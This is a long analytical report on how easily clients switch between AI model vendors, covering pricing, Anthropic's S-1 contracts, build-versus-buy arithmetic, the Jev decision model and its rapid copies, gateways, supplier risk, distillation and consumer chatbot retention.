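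Open models receive a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. If closed models cost six times as much per token, as Nicolas found for October 2026, open models with 45% of tokens would receive about 12% of spending, and with 30% of tokens they would receive about 7%. A startup that competes with closed models by hosting open ones can therefore attract a lot of traffic but earn relatively little revenue.

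Benchmark scores may leave out things that clients care about. Two models with the same score can differ in how well they follow a company's formatting rules, or in how often they fail halfway through a long task. Companies may also worry about privacy or customer support. A client that thinks the substitute is worse will stay with its current vendor, even if the client is mistaken.

In work described by MIT Sloan, researchers estimated that companies could save about $25 billion a year by using open models wherever it made sense, in a market of more than $35 billion. One of the researchers, Nagle, acknowledged that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which varies greatly between users. If that cost is high for large clients, the real saving could be far smaller. The $25 billion is therefore better read as clients' incentive to switch before those costs than as money they are wasting.

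More clients switched to cheaper vendors in 2026. US companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026), relaying a CNBC report. From February 8, 2026, they sent more than 30% every week, with a peak of 46%. An analyst at OpenRouter said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the best American ones.

This is the strongest evidence that many clients will change vendors when the saving is big and the quality is close enough. Some of the usage was probably new work rather than work moved from another vendor, and people who use a gateway are unusually willing to try a cheaper model. But within about a year, clients came to trust unfamiliar vendors, often from a country that worries their security departments. That is a concern for startups that rely on clients' reluctance to leave.

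### How clients respond to a price cut

Comparing prices between hosts of the same open-weight model is a better test of whether clients choose on price alone than comparing prices between different models. If they did, the cheapest host would win nearly all the business.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how much business a host gains by cutting its price. Better models cost more and also attract more use, so they compared hosts of the same model on the same day. They also adjusted for some hosts always being more popular than others. If one of three hosts of a Llama model cuts its price on Tuesday, for example, the estimate depends on how far its use rises above its usual level, compared with the change at the other two.

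The resulting price elasticity was −1.11. A host that cut its price by 10% would gain about 12% more tokens, since

0.9^(−1.11) ≈ 1.12

The host's revenue would rise by only about 1%, while its computing bill would rise by 12%. This is a surprisingly weak response to price for an identical model on a service built for comparing prices. The true elasticity could reasonably be anywhere between about −0.7 and −1.5, but even at −1.5, the cheapest host would come nowhere near taking the whole market.

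Some clients may be paying extra for speed or reliability. OpenRouter also lets clients leave the choice of host to its software, which factors in price. Some of the measured response therefore comes from the software, and clients who choose for themselves may be even less sensitive to price.

The estimate can't be the whole story, though. For a host whose clients always responded this way, the most profitable price would be

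price = cost × 1.11 ÷ (1.11 − 1)

or about ten times the cost of serving one more token. If hosts believed that, they would have little reason to undercut each other. In fact, hosts of open models change their prices much more often than closed vendors do. In a typical week, about 10.5% of open models' use went through a host that had just changed its price, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Hosts presumably expect to lose more clients over several months than the day-to-day data shows.

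The figure also doesn't directly measure switching from Claude to GPT, because it compares only hosts of the same open model. Closed vendors mostly keep a model at its launch price and introduce the next one at a similar price. For example, Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Clients get a better model for the same money, which may keep them from looking elsewhere.

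Many clients seem to accept that bargain. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes passages from the 2026 article reporting that the average price per token stayed fairly stable while the benchmark score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Companies used falling prices to buy better models. This favors a vendor that always has a better model ready. If a startup cuts the price of its old model, its clients may prefer to spend the same amount on a competitor's new one.

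### Several models, but mostly one

In June 2025, at least three quarters of firms on Azure, including those that used only one model, relied on a single model for more than 90% of their work. The share of firms using several models had risen from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50%, but most of these firms still put more than 90% of their use on one.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these firms were experimenting. That seems plausible, but for a substantial minority, a second model accounted for at least 15% of use, which seems more like regular work.

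These figures also count models, not vendors. A firm that used GPT-4 to review contracts and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to sort email would count as using several models, even though OpenAI made both. So would a firm that replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o halfway through a month. But the data misses firms that used OpenAI's models on Azure and Claude somewhere else. The share of firms that used several vendors could therefore be higher or lower than the share that used several models.

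Surveys give higher numbers because they cover everything a company uses. In the 2026 survey for Andreessen Horowitz described earlier, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three model families. That survey was taken a year later, covered large companies, and would count a single engineer trying out Gemini as testing. A company could use or test three model families and still send 95% of its work to OpenAI.

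Fradkin found that many apps on OpenRouter use several models at once, and the later paper found that users of the same coding app choose different models. Such an app has to stay connected to several vendors because its customers expect a choice, so using several models doesn't necessarily mean it is moving its own work between vendors. A vendor can lose the app's business gradually as individual users choose other models.

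A second vendor can limit what the main one charges even if it gets very little work. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on language models, 95% of it with one vendor and 5% with a rival. Because the company has already adapted its prompts to the rival, moving the remaining work would cost only $10,000, compared with $30,000 if it had never used the rival. If the main vendor raised its price by 10%, the company would pay an extra $19,000 a year, so switching would pay for itself in about six months. A company that had never used the rival would need about 19 months to recover the cost of switching, and might well accept the increase.

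Concentration on one model doesn't prove loyalty. A company might send 95% of its work to OpenAI this year and 95% to Google next year, and it would look equally concentrated in both. To measure loyalty, researchers would have to follow the same firms across all their vendors for several years, which neither data set allows.

### What Anthropic's contracts allow

Contracts show how easily clients could leave. Anthropic's terms became much clearer when it filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, and that usage fees from enterprises made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year.

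Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, a rough measure of future revenue already under contract, at the end of June. The figure combines money customers have already paid for future service with amounts due under non-cancellable deals (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026).

The contracted amount is small for a company of this size. Anthropic had revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). At that rate, the contracted amount would cover less than three months, and some of it is probably spread over several years. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, about 44 times the contracted amount, and must pay much of that even if its customers use very little.

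This difference helps explain why Anthropic wants enterprises to sign multi-year deals with minimum spending. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that AI labs will go further, because competition will push the price of running models toward cost and the labs' best chance of lasting profit is to deliberately build switching costs and embed themselves in their customers' operations. Anthropic's offers of cheaper tokens for longer commitments fit that prediction, but they would also make sense if the company only wanted to know how much computing power to order.

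A client should be careful about accepting a discount in return for a long commitment. Suppose it spends $1 million a year and can get 15% off by committing for three years. It would pay $2.55 million in total. If it instead paid full price for one year and then switched to a rival that did the same work for $700,000 a year, it would pay $2.4 million, plus the cost of switching. It would save money as long as switching cost less than $150,000. A 30% saving after a year doesn't seem far-fetched, because the price of any fixed level of quality is falling so quickly. But a client that always wants the newest model may not find such a saving, because the newest models have tended to cost about the same as the ones they replaced.

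Clients don't necessarily leave a vendor just because their contracts make it easy. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while most of its customers were free to leave. But that growth doesn't show that few of them left, because the remaining customers may have spent more. Companies expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up 52% from $1,358 in 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional bank of the US central bank. If a vendor lost clients that made up 20% of its revenue, but the rest raised their spending by 52%, its revenue would still grow by about 22%. In a market like this, a vendor can have a serious problem with retention for years before its total revenue falls.

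Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts revenue at $16.8 billion, up about 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's and to customers' objections to new data-retention rules. Seasonal effects may have contributed.

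If Mowshowitz's explanation is right, clients responded by giving Anthropic less new work, much as they seem to have done with Claude 3.7 when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. They don't seem to have moved much existing work elsewhere, or revenue would probably have fallen. But his explanation is an informed opinion, and nobody outside Anthropic can distinguish the clients who left from those whose usage grew more slowly.

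New model prices and contractual discounts, rather than departing clients, caused part of the slowdown. They reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is about 3.6% of third-quarter revenue, which suggests that Anthropic already gives up some revenue to keep clients. The flagged customers in the title had broken Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms. If Anthropic stops serving them, it will lose revenue from clients who wanted to stay.

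### How much of this applies to a startup

Anthropic is a poor stand-in for a startup in most ways. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it can survive a bad quarter and pay for another model. Much of its clients' apparent loyalty also comes from moving from one Claude model to the next. A vendor can keep clients this way only if it has a competitive new model whenever they are ready to upgrade. If a startup's next version is six months late, a client running the same tests may choose another vendor's model.

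Clients also have fewer reasons to be patient with a startup than with Anthropic. They can often buy Claude through a cloud account they already have, and a manager who chooses Anthropic won't have to explain who the company is. Contracts that can end at any time therefore leave a startup much more exposed to losing clients than Anthropic.

Having few clients makes this worse. Suppose a startup has 20 clients of equal size, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. On average it loses two a year, but it has about a 13% chance of losing at least four, and with them at least a fifth of its revenue. A vendor with 2,000 clients and the same 10% risk would almost never lose a fifth of them in one year, unless many left for the same reason. In practice the startup's risk is greater, because a few large clients usually provide much of its revenue, as they do even at Riskified.

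A startup may do better than the language-model data implies if its product is harder to replace. OpenRouter's clients can send the same request to another model and read the answer within seconds, but a merchant that tries a new fraud vendor has to wait weeks for chargebacks to judge the results. A startup that sells image labels lacks this protection because its clients can easily test a rival.

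*Contested Ground* (2025), a report by the economics consultancy Charles River Associates, finds that the data feedback loops that worried competition authorities in search and social media are largely absent from generative AI. This makes it easier for a startup to win clients from an established vendor, but also easier to lose them to a newer startup.

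## Can clients, distributors or suppliers replace the vendor?

A client may be able to replace a vendor by running a model itself. The gateway that carries the client's requests can send them to a different model, and the company whose model the vendor builds on can sell to the client directly. None of these companies has to find the vendor's customers first, so they are a greater threat to the vendor than an ordinary startup with a similar product.

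### When a client should build its own

Suppose a second-hand marketplace pays $1.00 per thousand calls to have its photographs labeled. Doing the work in-house would cost it $1.2 million a year at any volume, say $800,000 for four engineers and $400,000 for annotators, monitoring and spare servers. It would also spend 20 cents on computing per thousand calls. Building pays when

calls per year > fixed cost ÷ (API price per call − in-house cost per call)

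Here the marketplace saves 80 cents per thousand calls, so it needs more than 1.5 billion calls a year to recover the $1.2 million.

| Calls a year | API bill | In-house cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $100,000 | $1,220,000 |
| 500 million | $500,000 | $1,300,000 |
| 1.5 billion | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 5 billion | $5,000,000 | $2,200,000 |
| 20 billion | $20,000,000 | $5,200,000 |

If open-weight models and coding agents halve the fixed cost, building costs less than buying above 750 million calls. If the fixed cost stays the same but the vendor cuts its price to 60 cents, the threshold rises to 3 billion. If both happen, the threshold returns to 1.5 billion, and the vendor has cut its price by 40% only to keep its existing clients.

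The largest clients leave first because they can spread the fixed cost over more calls. The most that a client able to build its own model will pay per call is

in-house cost per call + fixed cost ÷ number of calls

which comes to 44 cents per thousand for a client with 5 billion calls, and 26 cents for one with 20 billion. If the vendor also spends 20 cents per thousand on computing, it can earn at most $1.2 million a year from either of them. That is the client's own fixed cost of building, so anything that makes building cheaper also lowers the most a vendor can earn from its best customers.

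Losing one of those customers can remove a large share of a vendor's revenue. A vendor with one client at 5 billion calls, ten at 500 million and 200 at 10 million would earn $12 million at the list price, 42% of it from the largest client. Cutting that client's price from $1 to 44 cents per thousand calls would keep the client, but the vendor would still lose 23% of its revenue.

Dropbox is the best-documented case of a large customer moving work in-house. It moved most of its users' files from Amazon's cloud to its own data centers, which helped cut costs by about $75 million over two years, according to its 2018 prospectus. AI companies' clients have made similar moves but haven't published their savings. Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025 while continuing to offer Claude and other vendors' models. That month, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the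 company relied heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for its customer-service agent because they were good, fast and cheap. In fraud scoring, Riskified has also lost merchants that moved the work in-house.

In these AI cases, a client could weaken a vendor by replacing it for only some requests. A coding company can send routine requests to its own model and pay for Claude only when a task is hard. The vendor keeps the client but loses much of the request volume.

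The calculation also leaves out differences in quality. If a fraud vendor's pooled data saves a merchant $500,000 a year that an in-house model would miss, the merchant should add that amount to the cost of building. With the fixed cost at $1.2 million, this raises the threshold from 1.5 billion calls to about 2.1 billion. A client buying image labeling has nothing similar to add unless the vendor's model is better than any the client could download.

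### A very cheap API

A vendor can charge so little that clients have no reason to build their own model. TypeSafe, the startup behind the decision model Jev, charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). If each decision takes 1,000 input tokens, a thousand decisions cost about four cents. A client that paid one engineer $200,000 a year to run its own version would have to make almost 4.8 billion decisions a year to break even, even if its computing were free.

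Jev is cheap partly because it answers only three kinds of question: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a score on a scale that the developer describes. A support department might send it a customer's message and ask whether the customer wants a refund, which of six teams should answer, and how urgent the problem is. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* that ordinary language models tend to reply in sentences, which the client's software must convert into something it can act on. Jev's answers don't need that conversion. Jev also returns a confidence number with its choices and scores, so the department can let software handle the high-confidence answers and pass the rest to a person.

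TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic, and the company published no weights, model card or benchmark scores at launch. Developers still created more than 3,000 code repositories exploring Jev in five days. A week after the launch, Constantin (2026) reported in *TypeSafe Jev* that Vercel had never seen a model adopted so quickly. Vercel hosts websites and apps and runs one of the gateways through which TypeSafe sells.

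### How quickly rivals copied Jev

TypeSafe released Jev on September 15, 2026. On October 1, Cloudflare, whose global network delivers and protects websites, announced two open-weight decision models in *Introducing Clef* (2026). It also launched a service that lets developers fine-tune such models on their own data. *A two-year moat, copied in two weeks* (Neely, 2026) attributes the comparison in its title to Michelle Chen, who runs Cloudflare's AI platform. By this account, the hard part was over once TypeSafe had shown what the product was and how its interface should look.

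The two launches were sixteen days apart, which is consistent with Neely's account, but that account is second-hand and the dates don't show when Cloudflare's engineers started. The comparison also leaves out the years of work behind the models Cloudflare started from. Cloudflare built Clef and the smaller Clef-flash by adding small trained components to unchanged Qwen models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters, according to Goodtech's *Modèles de décision* (2026). It would be fairer to say that a capable company starting from a good open model needed about two weeks to release a similar product.

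Clef processes the client's text and up to 64 questions in one pass, then calculates a probability for each permitted answer. This saves the time it would take to generate text. Goodtech reports the response times in the table, but they probably come from Cloudflare's own tests. Clef's prices come from a third-party list, *Cloudflare Workers AI*.

| Model | Median response time | Price per million input tokens | Downloadable weights |
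|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 524 ms | $0.042 | No |
| Clef | 209 ms | $0.240 | Yes |
| Clef-flash | 39 ms | $0.038 | Yes |

Speed is only part of quality, and these figures don't show which model makes better decisions. TypeSafe's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, says Jev is more capable than the copies. The larger Clef model costs nearly six times as much as Jev, and only Clef-flash is cheaper, by about 10%. A client that sends a trillion tokens a year would pay TypeSafe $42,000 and save $4,000 by switching to Clef-flash. Few companies would switch to save that much, but some that need an answer in 39 milliseconds would, such as a company that has to block a suspicious request before a page loads.

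Cloudflare made switching easy by having Clef accept requests in Jev's format, so developers don't have to restructure their data. Jev's confidence numbers may also make it easier to replace. TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, which means that when it is 90% confident, it should be right about 90% of the time. If a rival is equally well calibrated, 90% means the same thing on both, and the client, unlike the boot shop, can keep its thresholds. A cautious client would still test the new model on its own messages, but would have little else to redo.

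Other large companies released similar products at about the same time. OpenAI, where Almeida worked until 2024, launched a Decisions API at the end of September, and the data company Databricks released a similar function the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *Jev 日处理量达 1 万亿 Token*, a Chinese article that relays The Wall Street Journal. Shao (2026), in *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit*, describes OpenAI as "hot on its heels". On October 9, Cloudflare also announced a cheaper Clef-flash and Clef-omni, which also takes audio and video (*Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026)). In November it released the weights of two models that extract data from text (*An updated Clairic and Clairic-flash are now open-weight* (2026)).

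### What happened to Jev afterward

Jev kept growing through the first wave of copies. In late September, Almeida said that about a quarter of the Fortune 500 were using it and that it had been processing a trillion tokens a day for about a week. On October 9, eight days after Clef's launch, TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) put the share at a third. By then Jev was processing several trillion tokens a day, according to Bloomberg, as cited in 杨's *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元* (2026).

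These figures are impressive for a company with about 20 employees, but they are weak evidence of how much its clients depend on it. A company may count as a user after a single engineer tries Jev. TypeSafe says it has already saved customers millions of dollars in production, so at least some use it for real work. Eight days is also too short to see whether large companies will switch to Clef, since many would need longer than that to approve it.

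TypeSafe hasn't disclosed its revenue, but its price list allows a rough estimate. If clients paid full price, a trillion tokens a day would bring in $42,000, or about $15 million a year, and three trillion a day would bring in $46 million a year. At a trillion a day, TypeSafe would have taken in less than $700,000 in the sixteen days before Clef came out, compared with the $40 million it had raised before launch. It could not have recovered its development costs from those sixteen days of sales alone, so the investment makes sense only if TypeSafe can keep selling after the copies arrive.

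Investors evidently think TypeSafe can defend its business. After the first copies were public, Andreessen Horowitz led an $870 million round that valued the company at $7.5 billion. Martin Casado joined the board, seven years after he and Lauten warned founders not to rely on data moats. At today's price, TypeSafe would have to sell about 49 trillion tokens a day for its annual revenue to reach a tenth of that valuation.

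Almeida says Jev is profitable after operating costs. That is surprising at such a low price, and suggests that the model is very efficient to run. But it doesn't mean the business has a moat, because Cloudflare can run an efficient model too and may be willing to earn nothing on it. Cloudflare sells hosting, security and storage to developers. If a free decision model persuades a company to build its app on Cloudflare, revenue from those other products can cover the cost of the model.

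Neely concludes that advantage now comes from things a competitor can't see from outside, such as distribution, proprietary data and customer relationships. He grants that trust and integration delay a copycat's revenue, though they don't slow the copying. Jev's first month fits this quite well. Rivals could learn most of what they needed to know from its public interface, but it still led in users after they launched. Whether that lead lasts probably depends on how many clients build Jev into systems they are reluctant to change.

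### What a gateway takes over

TypeSafe could hardly have reached so many companies in a month without distributors, whose gateways spare a small vendor months of sales calls. A developer on Vercel already has an account, a payment method and code that connects to other models, so trying Jev takes a few lines of code. Netlify's *TypeSafe Jev now available in AI Gateway* describes the same convenience without an API key, the secret string that identifies a client's account with a vendor.

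A gateway takes over parts of the vendor's relationship with the client. The client sends its request to the gateway, which passes it to the vendor under its own agreement, returns the answer and adds the cost to the client's bill. The vendor may therefore handle a lot of traffic without knowing which clients sent it. If usage falls by a third, the vendor may not be able to tell whether one large client left or a thousand small ones cut back, or know whom to ask.

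The gateway can also choose the model. A client might name Jev in every request, but it could instead ask for any decision model below a certain price, or let the gateway switch when one vendor is slow. Clef accepts the same requests as Jev, so a gateway could move traffic from Jev to Clef without the client changing its code. The vendor would then have to persuade the gateway, as well as the client, to use its model.

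Suppose a vendor sells $2 million of predictions a year through a gateway and spends $1.2 million on computing, leaving a profit of $800,000. The gateway asks for 10% of sales, or $200,000, to keep the vendor as the default choice. If refusing would lose the vendor half its traffic, and with it $400,000 of profit, the vendor should agree to pay up to 20%. But if clients ask for the vendor by name and only a tenth of the traffic would move, it should pay at most $80,000, or 4%. OpenRouter's figures suggest that many clients do stick with a named model, which gives a popular vendor some protection.

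Stripe's agreement in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter could make gateways more powerful. Many software companies already use Stripe to charge their customers, and with OpenRouter it could also handle what those companies pay for models. If Stripe could see that the company charging $60 a month for a drafting tool spends $20 of this on tokens, it could offer to move the easier requests to a model that costs $5. This would save the client money by taking work away from its current vendor.

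A gateway is of little use for a product that needs a long integration, such as a fraud service connected to a merchant's refund and delivery systems. Clients that spend enough have a reason to buy directly and avoid the gateway's fee. If a gateway secretly favored its own models, developers would have good reason to switch to another gateway, which can be almost as easy as changing models.

### When a supplier changes the terms

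Many vendors build on a model that another company owns. Suppose a startup sells a contract-review API for $1 per contract. It pays an AI lab 50 cents for tokens, spends 20 cents on everything else and keeps 30 cents. If the lab raises its price by 20%, the startup keeps 20 cents, a third less than before. Unless it has another supplier, it must either accept the lower profit or try to pass the increase on to its clients.

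Price increases on existing models are uncommon because the price of a given level of quality is falling so fast. But a new model can cost more than the one it replaces. In November 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Haiku at four times the price of Claude 3 Haiku, saying that the new model was more intelligent. A month later it cut the price by a fifth. Startups could stay on the older model for a while, but labs eventually retire old models, and a startup whose rivals had upgraded might have wanted to switch sooner.

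Losing access to a model is rarer and more damaging. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, a startup with an AI code editor, relied on, giving it less than a week's notice. Press reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic didn't want to supply a competitor, but the sale to OpenAI never happened.

Suppliers can also enter the startup's market. Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, when Cursor was already one of its important customers. Since then it has competed with Cursor while supplying it, and it has a cost advantage because it doesn't pay the retail price for its own tokens. OpenAI has offered developers a free moderation tool since 2022 and extended it to images in September 2024, which is worse for a startup that charges for moderation than a price increase from its supplier would be.

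A lab is most likely to copy a product that is popular, simple and close to what its model already does. Contract review for one country's shipping insurers probably earns too little to interest a lab. Startups in small, awkward markets are therefore somewhat safer, though the size of those markets also limits how large they can become.

A vendor can depend on a supplier of data in the same way. In May 2025, Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk through the API or using them to train language models. New commercial apps outside Slack's marketplace could fetch only 15 messages a minute. At that rate, copying a million messages would take 46 days. This hurt companies like Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a business's software, including Slack. Salesforce described the change as a way to protect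 data, but it also sells AI products that benefit when competitors can't use that data.

In March 2025, Celonis, a German company whose software finds delays in business processes, sued SAP, a software company that sells a competing product. Celonis alleged that SAP made it unreasonably difficult and expensive for shared customers to give Celonis their data. The customers had created the data and may well have wanted Celonis to use it, but their permission wasn't enough because SAP controlled the only practical way to get it out.

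### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can use distillation to copy a model without seeing its weights. It sends the stronger model many inputs, records the answers, and trains its own model to give the same answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then spent less than $100 training Meta's LLaMA on them to produce Alpaca. Alpaca followed instructions much better than LLaMA but was far less capable than the best OpenAI models.

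Models that return probabilities are particularly easy to learn from. If a person labels a photograph "handbag", the student learns only that. If the teacher gives 70% to handbag, 25% to wallet and 5% to shoe, the student also learns that this bag looks rather like a wallet. Training adjusts the student's probabilities, q, to reduce

−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + pₖ log qₖ)

where the p's are the teacher's probabilities. The sum is smallest when the two sets match.

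Jev would label a million support messages of 500 tokens each for only $21. A student model trained on those labels would pick up Jev's mistakes and learn little about messages unlike those in the sample. But a company that only wants to sort support messages doesn't need it to handle anything else. Cloudflare had another option for Clef, which it built by training Qwen for the task.

AI labs try to prevent distillation by contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict clients from using their models' outputs to develop competing ones. OpenAI's 2023 business terms made an exception for classifiers that the client didn't distribute or sell. The marketplace could therefore train a private classifier to replace its image-labeling vendor, but a startup couldn't train one the same way and sell it to the marketplace.

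Terms that forbid clients from training a competing model on the vendor's outputs are difficult to enforce. A rival that sends a million support messages looks like an ordinary client with a million messages to sort. The contract binds only the companies that accepted it, so someone who finds the outputs online may be free to use them. Copyright offers little help, because US law doesn't protect material that a machine produced without a human author. The vendor can close a suspicious account, but the rival may already have collected the outputs it needs.

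### How a vendor can protect itself

Staying neutral helps with suppliers as well as clients. Windsurf lost its access when it seemed about to join a competitor, and labs have less reason to cut off an independent startup. Neutrality doesn't stop a lab from launching a rival product, though, and the founders may have to turn down a good offer for the company to preserve it.

A vendor can also keep a second supplier ready. Suppose the contract-review startup has revenue of $5 million a year and would need 45 days to move to another model. If its supplier cut off access with five days' notice, the startup would lose 40 days of revenue, or about $548,000. With a 10% chance of this each year, the expected annual loss is about $55,000, so a tested alternative is worth keeping if it costs less than that, even without counting clients who would leave for good. The startup could also credibly threaten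 to switch when it negotiates prices. But its clients can sign up with the same two labs, so a second supplier does more to control the startup's costs than to protect its revenue.

A supplier can't withdraw a model if the startup has its own copy. A startup that downloads Clef, whose license allows commercial use, can keep running it even if Cloudflare never releases another version. It has to pay for engineers and servers, and it faces the same break-even calculation as the marketplace, except that it can spread the cost over all its clients. Rivals can download the same model, so the startup still needs to add something of its own.

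Exclusive data is harder to copy than a model. A rival that trained a model on a fraud vendor's scores could learn that the combination of a new account and a parcel forwarder is risky, but not which phones criminals used last night. TypeSafe has little protection of this kind so far, since clients can use Jev without letting the company keep any of the data they send.

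## Are consumer-facing AI products harder to displace?

A company with its own popular assistant doesn't risk a gateway sending its users to another model. But those users can leave within minutes, and most pay nothing. The best-known assistants have kept very large audiences despite strong competition, while other consumer apps have lost most of their users faster than a large company can approve a new vendor.

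### The two businesses side by side

| | Model API sold to businesses | Consumer AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Dozens to thousands, often with a few very large ones | Up to millions, nearly all small |
| How they choose | Tests, pilots and security reviews | Trying the app, or using what is already on the phone |
| Time to leave | Days for a simple API, months for a complex one | Minutes |
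| Price | Often negotiable | Free, or a posted monthly price |
| Feedback | What the client sends and allows | The whole conversation, usually with a right to learn from it unless the user objects |
| Brand | End users rarely know it | People ask for it by name |
| Habit | Software keeps calling the API | The user has to keep opening the app |
| Cost of winning a buyer | High for each client | Low for each person, high in total |

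Riskified's three largest merchants paid it an average of about $29 million each in 2025. A consumer product would need about 120,000 subscribers on a $20 monthly plan to bring in as much in a year as one of those merchants. None of those subscribers can demand a discount, and losing one would barely affect revenue.

Consumer revenue comes disproportionately from a small share of users. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) reports that nearly half of US consumers use AI, but in August only 4.5% had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The top 10% of spenders account for about half of all spending, mostly on coding, productivity and creative tools. These people probably compare products more carefully than occasional users do.

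API vendors may be harder to displace than consumer products because their customers keep using them by default. Once an online boot shop connects its server to a fraud-detection API, every order goes to that vendor until an engineer changes the code. A person using a chatbot on their phone has to choose to open it each time. A chatbot subscription falls somewhere in between, since it renews until the person cancels.

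How much a company can spend to win a user depends on how long people stay. If a constant share of users leaves each month,

value of a new user = monthly profit per user ÷ monthly churn

where churn is the share that leaves. Suppose an app makes 40 cents a month per user, after paying for the computing of those who use it free. At 25% churn a new user is worth $1.60, so an ad that costs $3 per install loses money. At 5% churn the same user is worth $8. An API vendor that makes $100,000 a year from each client and loses 10% of its clients a year could spend up to $1 million to win one, ignoring interest, which would pay for a lot of sales calls.

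Even well-known assistants gain some of their users through advertising. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower data, reports that OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on advertising in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and Anthropic almost thirteen times as much. Consumer companies can also sell ads. ChatGPT began testing them in early 2026, and Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that roughly 26% of ChatGPT's responses contain one. A vendor whose model runs inside a client's product can't use ads to earn money from people who don't pay.

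### How far ChatGPT's lead has shrunk

ChatGPT's share fell on most measures in 2025 and 2026, but the size of its remaining lead depends heavily on the measure. The table uses web visits from Similarweb, Sensor Tower's user figures from EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*, daily app users from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and Graphite's estimates from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

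| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, worldwide | June 2025 | 76% | Under 9% | 2% |
| Web visits, worldwide | May 2026 | 53% | 27–28% | Almost 9% |
| Monthly users, web and app | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Daily app users, US | January 2026 | 45.3% | About 25% | 1.5% |
| Daily app users, US | April 2026 | 38.1% | About 25% | 13.1% |
| Sessions on six chatbots, web and app | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

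A product's share can fall even if none of its users leave. ChatGPT's web visits stayed roughly flat while the category grew. Sensor Tower also seems to count a person once for each assistant they use. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT keeps all its users but its share falls from 100% to 67%.

ChatGPT's lead is much bigger in sessions than in users because sessions count every visit. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once is a user of both, but ten of their eleven sessions are with ChatGPT. Graphite's figure also leaves out Meta AI and Copilot, but it is still the best evidence here for consumer loyalty because it suggests that many people who tried a rival kept doing most of their work in ChatGPT.

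Until recently, an assistant could grow without taking much from the others. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) studied seven assistants' mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that major launches tended to enlarge the market. That may be changing. According to the September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), daily use of US chatbot apps other than Copilot fell for three months in a row, and in August was 13.9% below its May peak. Students' summer break could explain some of that decline.

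### How many people stay

In February 2026, ChatGPT's churn was 25% and Claude's was 36%, down from 55% the previous August, according to Apptopia (2026). Meta AI's was 53% in August 2026. These rates count people, most of whom pay nothing, so they are not directly comparable with Riskified's much stronger retention figure, which measures revenue. Riskified's existing merchants as a group paid it more in 2025 than the year before.

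A 25% monthly churn rate can't apply equally to all ChatGPT users. If a random quarter of them left every month, only 3% of this January's users would remain next January. More likely, newcomers try it and leave while established users stay, and some who leave come back.

The July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of US users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used more. Regular use meant opening an app at least five times in a month. Fortune (2026) reported an earlier Apptopia figure that one in five users used several apps.

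Surveys find more overlap. In PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, 70% of respondents used ChatGPT for learning and 60% used Gemini, so at least 30% used both. Surveys count occasional use and use outside the app, which probably explains much of the difference. A business client can use a second vendor as leverage in negotiations, but a consumer can hope for little more than a special offer when they try to cancel.

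People who try a second chatbot don't usually use their first one less. For four pairs of apps, Apptopia compared how long people spent in their original app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one. Time in the original app rose in three of the pairs. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. People may download a second chatbot when they have more work for AI in general, so the three increases don't show that trying a rival made anyone more loyal to their original app.

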